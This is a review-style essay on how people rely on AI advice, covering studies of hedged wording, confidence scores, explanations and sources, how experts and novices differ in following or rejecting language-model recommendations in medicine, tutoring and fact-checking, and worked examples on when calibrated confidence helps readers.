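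Suppose a physicist finds a mistake in 60% of the rationales for wrong answers and thinks she has found one in 10% of those for right answers. If she finds a mistake, the chance that the answer is right falls from 75% to 33%, and if she finds none, it rises to 87%. To a novice, nearly every rationale looks fine whether the answer is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and her estimate should stay at 75%. If the rationale convinces her anyway, she is treating its fluency as evidence that the answer is right, but models also write fluently when they are wrong.

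The two roles can overlap. "I'm not sure that they stick together" is testimony about one step, and it shows a physicist which step to check. Some checks need little knowledge. For example, anyone can notice that an explanation gives two different dates for the same event.

### Phrasing, sources and contradictions

A small change in a hedge's wording can alter how much it affects people's reliance on a model. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, compared first-person with impersonal hedges. According to the summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the model when it was wrong, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective, possibly because the impersonal version could be about medicine itself. A patient might take it to mean that doctors disagree, which gives her no reason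 to doubt this answer more than any other. The hedges were added to the model's output, so the experiment tested how people respond to the words, not whether a model can choose them.

A second study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), tested the effects of explanations, sources and inconsistencies in answers to general-knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. This fits the distinction between testimony and evidence quite well, because most people can't check an explanation of an unfamiliar fact but can follow a link or spot a contradiction.

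However, only between 22% and 28% of people followed the links, according to Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) in *Show me the evidence*. They suggest that the sources may have helped mainly by looking credible. Kim and colleagues had chosen sources with correct, high-quality information, but a poor source, or one that doesn't support the answer, might look just as credible to someone who never opens it.

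### One score, scored steps or shaded words

A model's confidence usually varies between claims in the same paragraph. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show readers which claims the model is less confident in. The 192 participants, in four groups of 48, all had a university degree, and none worked in medicine. They answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which got four right. Before deciding whether to accept the model's answer, they could open the links in it or search the web.

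Everyone saw the same answers, but three groups also saw the model's uncertainty:

- One group saw a single percentage for the whole answer, which the model had stated itself.
- Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The model had stated these too, and a program then adjusted them.
- The third saw the answer with each word shaded in red according to its token probability. Darker red meant more uncertainty.

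| Uncertainty shown | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 47% | 4.25 |
| One score | 77% | 56% | 4.09 |
| Scored steps | 82% | 51% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 88% | 58% | 4.16 |

Shading the words raised participants' agreement with the model from 67% to 73% overall, and agreement rose for both wrong and right answers. A dark word may only mean that the model could have used a synonym. If most of the text is pale, the shading may reassure people more than it warns them. Some participants found it a useful guide to what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

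The single score and the scored steps didn't reliably change agreement, but they made people less sure of their own answers. The scored steps also reduced checking. People who saw them clicked on links 0.32 times per question, compared with 0.56 for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web less too. (The paper treats these figures as the share of questions on which people clicked, but one of its error ranges goes above 100%, so they are more likely average numbers of clicks.) Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere.

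None of the uncertainty displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without them and between 62% and 65% with them. These differences could easily be due to chance. The group that checked less did no worse, so checking can't have helped much. Even with a search engine, people accepted about half of the wrong answers. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got four of the eight questions right.

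In the planned analysis, the groups didn't differ in their confidence in the model's answers. In a later exploratory analysis in the same paper, people trusted the model most when they saw the scored steps, but the averages don't match the earlier ones, so the planned analysis is safer to rely on.

The three displays differ in more than their level of detail. One is a bar, one a diagram and one coloured text, and the coloured text uses a different measure of uncertainty from the other two. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail needs its own method in practice. That is fair if the aim is to compare realistic designs, but the study then can't show that finer detail caused the effects. They also tested many outcomes, and the increase in agreement only just reached the usual threshold for significance.

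### Explaining the doubt or the verdict

A model could also explain why it is unsure. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' study, 208 people judged a system that checked claims from professional fact-checking websites. A Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters labelled each claim true or false, and the researchers calculated its certainty from its token probabilities. Everyone saw the verdict and the certainty as a percentage. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, a second read an explanation of the uncertainty, and a third read only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

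One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model called it false, with 31% certainty. The explanation of the verdict was that the claim distorts a quotation saying that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy within three years. The explanation of the uncertainty listed phrases in the claim and the evidence that agreed or conflicted. For example, "expended to" in the evidence matches "invested in building" in the claim, which lowered the model's certainty that the claim was false. A reader can check the explanation of the verdict against the source, but it is hard to see how she could use the explanation of the uncertainty.

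For each of eight claims, participants chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research. They could open two evidence documents with a click. The style of explanation made no reliable difference to their choices:

| Explanation | Used the verdict when right | Used it when wrong | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
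| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

It also did not change how much people trusted the system or how confident they were in their decisions. People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, and opened fewer documents when they had one. As with the scored steps in the medical study, people partly used the explanation in place of checking, and their decisions were not clearly better or worse.

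In all three groups, people told right verdicts from wrong ones much better than readers in earlier studies. Treating "use the verdict" as acceptance gives an AUC of about 0.69, compared with 0.58 for Palod and colleagues' participants who read an explanation supporting the model's answer. Access to the evidence is the most likely reason, since nearly everyone opened some of it. The comparison is rough because choosing to do more research is not the same as calling a verdict wrong, and these claims were probably easier to check than problems from an engineering entrance exam.

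The percentage clearly affected people, who used 63% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 47% of those below it. But relying on it couldn't help them, because the researchers had chosen claims so that high certainty was as common for wrong verdicts as for right ones. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule was therefore 1, and an ideal reader would have ignored the percentage. Villavicencio and colleagues also balanced their questions by correctness and by the size of the model's uncertainty, which may have weakened the link between the two in the same way.

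Balanced designs like these are good for measuring whether people respond to uncertainty but poor for measuring whether it helps them, because selecting the questions removes the information that would make the uncertainty useful. This is true even when the uncertainty comes from a real model.

### Reasons that readers can check

If a rationale is evidence, it should help more on tasks where ordinary people can follow the reasoning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people visual puzzles and verbal problems. In the visual puzzles, people had to infer the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In the verbal problems, taken from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, they had to reason from a short text.

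In the first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. On their own, they got 37% right. When they saw the model's answer, this rose to 50%. They then saw an explanation, either in words or as a map of the parts of the image that mattered most. Accuracy barely changed, at 49%, but their confidence rose from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

A second experiment with 100 people confirmed that the explanations did little to help people solve visual puzzles. People who saw only the model's answer were about as accurate as those who also saw an explanation or the model's probabilities. When the model was wrong, those who read a written explanation found the right answer only 16% of the time.

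The LSAT results were very different. Eighty people, 20 in each group, answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them.

| Shown with the model's answer | Agreed when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 28% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89% | 48% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 55.5% |
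| Probability of each option | 55% | 35% | 47.0% |

On LSAT questions, people who saw the model's explanation did better than the model alone, which scored 60%. They followed the model more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong, so the explanation helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. In the visual puzzles, the reader first has to match a description in words to a pattern of shapes.

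This explanation is plausible, but Cohen and colleagues didn't measure whether people could or did check the reasoning. The explanation also doesn't account for why the experts' reasons, taken from an earlier study, helped so much less. The estimates are rough because each group had 20 people, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of errors, which suggests that one set was copied by mistake. Still, the gain of 24 percentage points is large, and it shows that readers may benefit from seeing how a problem is solved even if they couldn't solve it themselves.

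Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that people could not check. Their main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

In the paper's own table, false trust was highest, at 47%, when people saw only the answer. It was 44% with an explanation supporting the answer, 42% with the full reasoning and 41% with arguments on both sides. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that explanations and written-out reasoning increase false trust. The supporting explanation mainly raised acceptance of right answers, so wrong ones made up a smaller share of the answers people accepted. The paper reports no significance tests for these differences.

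DeepSeek R1 solved the problems, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote reasons why each answer might be right or wrong, whatever R1's confidence was. These arguments on both sides therefore didn't express R1's own doubt, though they look as if they did. For one integral that R1 had solved correctly, the reasons against were mostly mistakes that a student might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. Every answer came with reasons to doubt it, so if the arguments helped, they probably did so by making people think harder.

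People's sense of whether an explanation had helped them was a poor guide to how well they judged the answer. In 83% of cases, they said the supporting explanations had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, even though another model had written those explanations afterwards. They found the actual reasoning helpful in only 57% of cases. When they did, they accepted more answers (87%, compared with 36% when they didn't) but judged fewer correctly (56%, compared with 67%). Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates an explanation's plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable it seems, from its utility, which is whether it helps people achieve their goal. Asking users which explanations they like measures only plausibility.

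### Why people read the same hedge differently

People disagree about what words such as "probably" mean. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found large differences in what people take "very confident" to mean. A list that assigns 0.51 to "about even" gives an average, and an individual reader may take the phrase to mean a much higher or lower probability.

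Two readers can also interpret a hedge the same way and still reach different conclusions, because they started with different expectations. If the model writes "I'm not sure" three times as often with wrong answers as with right ones, a reader who expects it to be right 90% of the time should give a hedged answer a 75% chance of being right. A reader who expects 60% should give it a 33% chance. Researchers who ask readers only how likely the answer is to be right can't tell whether the readers interpreted the hedge differently or started with different expectations.

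It may also be unclear what the hedge applies to. "I'm not sure" before a paragraph about a drug could refer to the dose, the side effects or everything in it. Numbers can have the same ambiguity. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight people about chatbots that show their confidence, and found that they interpreted percentages in different ways. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations during the interview.

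### What numbers gain and lose

A number can separate 60% confidence from 80%, which models' hedges do badly, and it is easy to compare with how often the answers are right. It also helps a reader decide whether to check an answer. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always catches an error if there is one, and a missed error would waste two hours. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 10 ÷ 120, or about 8%. "Probably" is too vague to show whether the chance is that high, but if the model says "95%" and that number is accurate, the chance of an error is only 5% and the reader can skip the check.

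A precise percentage can mislead when it is inaccurate, as with small models that give 90% or more for nearly everything. A single percentage also doesn't show which part of a long answer is doubtful, whereas a hedge can go next to the doubtful claim. Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed exact, but some found them vague without an explanation of where they came from.

The researchers compared the formats by showing 5,151 American adults one chatbot conversation each. The question was about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was right or wrong. Some people saw "high confidence" or "low confidence", as a small label or a more prominent bubble, and others saw 85% or 30%. Another group saw source icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed. Other groups saw source icons alone or no indicator.

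The researchers assigned confidence levels independently of whether the answer was right. High confidence raised the perceived accuracy of an answer from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Readers also rated correct answers higher than incorrect ones, by almost exactly the same amount. Both effects are small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, but it is a little worrying that an arbitrary label affected ratings as much as correctness did.

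The indicator's format mattered even less. Trust was slightly higher with small labels than with percentages (by 0.13 standard deviations), and neither differed reliably from showing no indicator. Percentages also did not create a larger gap in perceived accuracy between high and low confidence than words did. This is surprising, since "30%" sounds much worse than "low confidence". People trusted the medical answers least, whatever the indicator.

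When participants learned whether the answer was right, the effect of the format on trust disappeared. Trust fell further after a confident error than after one marked as doubtful. Warren and colleagues take this as a reason for chatbots to err on the side of low confidence. But participants saw only one answer, and a daily user might learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unnecessary.

The experiment measured impressions, so it can't show whether any format makes people check answers more or decide better. In a separate survey of 1,000 regular AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways to check an answer. Most people preferred to search online or look at the sources.

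Cohen and colleagues measured people's decisions. On the visual puzzles, people who saw the model's probability for each option rated the probabilities as clearer than the explanations. They got 60.5% right, which was not reliably better than with the model's answer alone. On the LSAT questions, the probabilities didn't help at all.

The numbers for the visual puzzles did contain useful information. The researchers applied a simple rule to the answers from the group that had seen them. The rule used the model's answer when the model's top probability was well above its second, and otherwise kept the person's own answer. This raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The researchers designed the rule afterwards, so the second figure may be somewhat too high, but it suggests that people didn't make full use of the numbers they saw.

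## What experts and novices do with AI advice

A common claim is that novices over-rely on AI advice, following it when it is wrong, while experts under-rely on it, rejecting it when it is right. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) make this claim in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, citing earlier work. They report that Nourani and colleagues (2020), Bayer and colleagues (2022) and Jussupow and colleagues (2021) found that people who knew more about a subject trusted decision-support systems less and followed them less often. In Jussupow and colleagues' research, experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while wrong advice misled novices more easily.

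These papers mostly concern systems that predate language models, so they are weak evidence of how experts or novices react to a fluent explanation. Newer studies support parts of the claim, but several results contradict it.

### Four meanings of expertise

Whether the claim holds depends partly on whom a study counts as an expert. Researchers use at least four measures:

- tested knowledge, or how many questions about the subject a person gets right without help
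- professional standing, such as a job, a qualification or years of practice
- self-rated knowledge
- familiarity with AI, through training or frequent use

The same person can be an expert on one measure and a novice on another. In a study of tutors, the professionals scored slightly lower without help than people outside the profession. Wolczynski and colleagues call people experts if they rate their own financial knowledge highly, and note that the word implies no professional knowledge. They argue that this confidence is the main reason people reject advice. If they are right, an overconfident amateur will reject as much advice as a professional, and researchers who measure only self-ratings will conclude that experts rely too little on advice.

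Self-rated knowledge may affect how often people follow advice without affecting how well they judge it. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants who rated their own knowledge higher were not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Tutors and non-tutors

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific. Participants read short messages in which a tutor praised a student after a maths problem, and judged whether the praise was effective. Good praise is sincere and specific, and credits effort more than talent. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the right answers, and all participants completed a training module first.

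Each participant judged 20 messages in each of five conditions. In four of the conditions, GPT-4 labelled the praise as effective or not, and the researchers chose the messages so that 16 of its 20 labels were right. GPT-4 also gave its reasoning in text, highlighted the relevant phrases, or did both. The table lists tutors first and non-tutors second.

| Shown | Accuracy | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right |
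|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% / 71.4% | 51.6% / 53.6% | 25.1% / 22.3% |
| Label only | 70.3% / 74.2% | 66.0% / 75.5% | 20.6% / 13.4% |
| Label and reasoning | 72.6% / 74.8% | 75.0% / 79.7% | 15.6% / 11.5% |
| Label and highlighting | 70.7% / 76.2% | 65.4% / 79.2% | 20.2% / 9.9% |
| All three | 72.9% / 76.8% | 71.8% / 83.9% | 16.0% / 8.3% |

Non-tutors followed the AI more often than tutors did. This made them more accurate overall, because the AI was usually right, but they also made more errors when it was wrong. Tutors rejected more of the AI's correct labels. Neither group matched the 80% that the AI scored alone.

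Chen and colleagues measure over-reliance by people's error rate when the AI was wrong. This measure overstates the AI's influence, because people who saw no label also got about half of these messages wrong. Seeing a wrong label raised the error rate by 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for non-tutors.

The textual reasoning increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance. Compared with the label alone, tutors' errors rose by 9 points when the AI was wrong and fell by 5 when it was right. Non-tutors' errors moved the same way but by less (4 and 2 points), perhaps because they already followed most of the labels. With the label and reasoning, the two groups no longer differed reliably in over-reliance or under-reliance. The highlighting had no reliable effect on either, and neither explanation reliably improved accuracy. Tutors spent about 10 seconds on each message with the reasoning,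 up from 6 with the label alone.

Tutors and non-tutors followed the AI at different rates, but they barely differed in how well they could tell when to follow it. With the label alone, the AUC of their decisions to follow the AI was 0.57 for tutors and 0.56 for non-tutors. With the reasoning, it was 0.55 and 0.54.

The non-tutors' advantage therefore depended on the AI's accuracy. If the AI had been right less than about 57% of the time and people had followed the labels just as often, the tutors would have done better. The groups also differed in age, with a mean of 22 for the tutors and 39 for the non-tutors.

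### When rejecting advice makes sense

An expert can reject correct advice without making a mistake in judgment. Suppose an AI gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, a specialist gets 90% right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26% of the questions. She will be right on 18% and the AI on 8%. With no other information, she should keep her own answer whenever they disagree. She will then reject correct advice in almost a third of the disagreements, which researchers would record as under-reliance.

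A novice who gets 60% right disagrees with the AI more often, and the AI is right in 73% of those disagreements. If he follows it every time, as he should, a study would record over-reliance in the other 27%, where the AI is wrong. The error counts could therefore match the common claim even if both people were using the advice as well as they could.

Unlike the specialist, the tutors had no more reason than anyone else to overrule the AI on this task. Judging by their answers without the AI, they would have disagreed with about 30% of its labels, and the label would have been right in about two thirds of those cases. That proportion was almost the same for the non-tutors.

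Experts' small gains from AI advice don't show that they rely on it too little. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. The specialists may have ignored useful suggestions or already thought of them.

A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gives stronger evidence of help going unused. It tested 26 attending physicians, who have completed their training, and 24 residents, who are still in training. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for those who could use a language model and 74% for those with only the usual resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than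 the group without it. Physicians therefore benefited little from access to the model, although this may simply be because they didn't know how to question it well.

### Seniority among physicians

Two studies of breast imaging compared doctors with different amounts of experience, and both showed them right and wrong advice.

| Readers | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
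| Mammograms: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Written cases: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Written cases: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The mammogram figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists relied too much on the suggestions, rating more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

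Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 written cases that ChatGPT had generated and two radiologists had checked. Each case included an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. The estimate either fitted the case or was off by at least 33 percentage points. Accuracy in the table refers to the next step the residents recommended, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

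Wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced residents, but early-stage residents did much worse with them, especially on malignant cases, where the share they got correct fell from 92% to 48%. The advanced residents were also more confident in the correct estimates than the early-stage residents (a median of 5 out of 5, compared with 4) and less confident in the wrong ones (1, compared with 3). This doesn't fit the claim that experts under-rely on advice.

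There were only ten residents at each level, and nobody answered without an estimate, so some of the early-stage residents' errors may reflect a lack of skill. The advanced residents may also have had an easier task than the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. A written case describes the findings, so a wrong estimate can visibly contradict the text, but a radiologist has to find the evidence in the mammogram.

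### Lay people, students and practising doctors

Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran experiments on skin diagnosis with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The AI gave a diagnosis with its confidence, and some versions added an explanation. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the explanations were similar images, a heat map of the important parts of the image, or plain-language text from a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026.

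*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the language model's explanations had the largest effects on lay people both when the AI was right, improving their accuracy by about 13%, and when it was wrong, reducing it by about 21%. If both figures are percentage points from the same baseline, these explanations help lay people on average only if the AI is right more than about 62% of the time.

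The physicians' accuracy did not drop when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. Coursework may therefore protect people from wrong advice less than experience making diagnoses does, although the students presumably also knew less than the physicians.

Even the physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, particularly if the suggestion came with a language model's explanation. A doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis can compare it with the explanation, but one who reads the explanation first may examine the patient's skin with the AI's answer in mind. Because the order affects how much experts rely on advice, a study that always shows the advice last may make them look more resistant to it than they would be at work.

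### Radiologists and three formats of advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

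| Format | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically reliable.

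Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists detect the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice much less often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The reasoning had an advantage over the diagnosis alone because radiologists followed correct advice more often and GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. In the subset of cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

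The list's poor result is surprising, because listing alternatives is one way to show uncertainty, and doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list seem complete, so radiologists stop looking for more. But this doesn't fully explain why radiologists so often chose the first item when it was wrong.

Neither seniority nor specialty changed the pattern much. Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning whether or not they had more than 12 years in the field. So did specialists working on cases from their own field, who gained 13 points from it and about 4 from the list. Each format had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so the study could have detected only large differences between the subgroups.

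### Both errors in the same physicians

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to each answer 16 multiple-choice questions before seeing any advice. The physicians then saw an answer from Llama 4 Scout with passages from medical texts, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with gains at every level of experience. Part of the gain could come from taking a second look at the question.

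Physicians switched to the model's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and they kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong. As a group, they under-relied and over-relied on the model at nearly the same rate.

Their decisions depended heavily on the cited passages. Before making a final choice, each physician rated whether each passage supported the model's answer.

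| | At least one passage seemed to support the model | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. Experts should be better than novices at noticing this, but in 15 of 23 cases physicians gave up a correct answer after judging that a passage supported the wrong one. The numbers are small, and the passages may not have caused the switches. Physicians saw the model's answer before they rated the passages, so those inclined to accept it may also have judged its sources more generously.

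### What experts notice in a text

Experts and novices may also use different parts of a text to judge how much its author knows. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) studied this with human authors in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*. People who knew little about a topic gave authors credit for specific statements, true or false, while people who knew more marked them down for false ones.

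This would help explain why a model's fluent detail can mislead novices. *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, an Association for Psychological Science column on teaching psychology, cites the study for a related point, that non-experts may struggle to detect a model's errors. The evidence is indirect, since people may judge a chatbot differently from how they judge another person.

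The same habit could make experts reject good advice. A physician who finds one false detail in an explanation may trust the whole answer less, although a model can give a correct diagnosis with a faulty reason. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study mostly didn't do this. When the model showed step-by-step reasoning, they followed correct diagnoses 94% of the time if the explanation contained errors and 91% if it didn't.

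### Familiarity with AI

Knowing about AI doesn't reliably protect people from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a summer 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

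Physicians who received recommendations without deliberate errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. If the flawed recommendations lowered scores only on the cases they addressed, the loss on those cases was about twice the 12-point average difference. The effect on physicians who read the flawed advice may have been larger, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. All participants had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

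DHInsights reports a survey in which heavier users of AI were more likely to trust its output than people who don't usually rely on it. Frequent use may increase trust, or people who trust AI may use it more. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists with advanced IT skills showed broadly the same pattern across the formats as those with basic skills.

A warning about the specific case may help more than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning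 than the others, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

Professionals can benefit from a signal that separates good advice from bad, even when they know the subject. The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rating of each case and how much from the general accuracy figure. Three other language models produced the ratings, so ChatGPT was not expressing its own uncertainty.

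## When a calibrated explanation helps, and whom

A warning that a recommendation is doubtful is useful to a physician only if it could change what she does. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this idea to explanations in general. They measure the value of a piece of information by the improvement it makes possible:

value of information = best expected score with it − best expected score without it

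One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't, and doing no biopsy scores a fixed amount in between, say 0.5. She should do the biopsy if disease is more likely than not. An explanation that raises her estimate from 60% to 90% doesn't help her decide, because she would do the biopsy either way. One that lowers it to 40% changes her decision and raises her expected score from 0.4 to 0.5.

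### A two-option example

Suppose a model answers questions that each have two options. On half of them it is confident and right 90% of the time, and on the other half it is doubtful and right 50% of the time, so it gets 70% right overall. Suppose also that readers are equally accurate on both halves and that their errors are independent of the model's. Only readers who see the model's confidence can tell the two halves apart.

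A novice who can only guess does best by following the model on every question, which gives her 70% accuracy. Seeing the model's confidence tells her which of its answers are no better than a coin toss, but her own guesses are no better either, so she still gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

An expert who is right 80% of the time should ignore the model if she can't see its confidence. If she can, she should follow it on the half of the questions where it is confident and trust herself on the rest, which gives her an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85. Seeing the model's confidence raises her accuracy by five percentage points but doesn't improve the novice's.

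Now suppose either reader can look up the right answer, but each lookup deducts 0.3 from the 1 point for a right answer, leaving 0.7. Without the model's confidence, the novice scores 0.70 whether she follows the model or looks everything up. With it, she can follow the confident answers and look up the others, which scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80. The expert has no reason to look anything up, because her own answers already score 0.80 on average, and the model's confidence still raises her score to 0.85. The novice now gains 0.10, twice the expert's gain of 0.05.

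The same calculation for a wider range of readers gives:

| Reader's accuracy alone | Score without → with confidence, no lookup | Gain | Score without → with confidence, lookup possible | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.05 |
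| 90% | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0 |

If readers can't look anything up, a calibrated explanation helps most when the reader is exactly as accurate as the model. It helps less if the reader knows less, because they have little to replace a doubtful answer with, or if they know more, because they have less need of a confident one. If readers can look up the answer, even a complete beginner benefits as much as anyone.

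The lookup penalty of 0.3 happens to be the one that favours the novice most. At 0.1, she would look everything up and ignore the model, and at 0.5, she would do no better by looking things up than by guessing. In both cases, the model's confidence would not help her. She gains more than the expert only if the penalty is between 0.2 and 0.4.

The expert's figures assume that she decides whether to look something up before comparing her answer with the model's. If she compares first, a disagreement is a warning even when she can't see the model's confidence. She disagrees with the model on 38% of the questions and is right in only 63% of those cases, so she should look them up. Doing so raises her score to 0.826. Seeing the confidence as well raises it to 0.851, a gain half as large as when she decided before comparing. The novice has no answer of her own to compare, so she depends on the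 model for any warning.

The result also depends on the assumption that readers are equally accurate on both halves. Suppose the questions that are hard for the model are also hard for the expert, who gets 95% of the confident half and 65% of the doubtful half right. She still averages 80%, but without a lookup she should now keep her own answer every time, so the model's confidence doesn't help her. This may be common, since a rare disease is probably hard for both the doctor and the model.

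### Real readers

Novices who can't look anything up resemble the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study, whose own answers were no more accurate when the hedges matched the model's confidence. Warren and colleagues' fact-checking study is closer to the situation of novices who can check, since its participants could open the evidence with one click and had up to five minutes per claim. With the evidence this easy to reach, 64% of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. People who trusted the system less also reported using the evidence more often, although the correlation was small (−0.29). A developer who wants hedges to help novices may therefore do better to make answers easy to check than to improve the wording of the hedges.

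All the scores in the example are for readers who use the information perfectly. Guo and colleagues distinguish this ideal from what people actually do. The theoretic value of an explanation is the most anyone could gain from using the available information well. The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people's own decisions don't already capture. The behavioral value is the actual effect of showing people the explanation.

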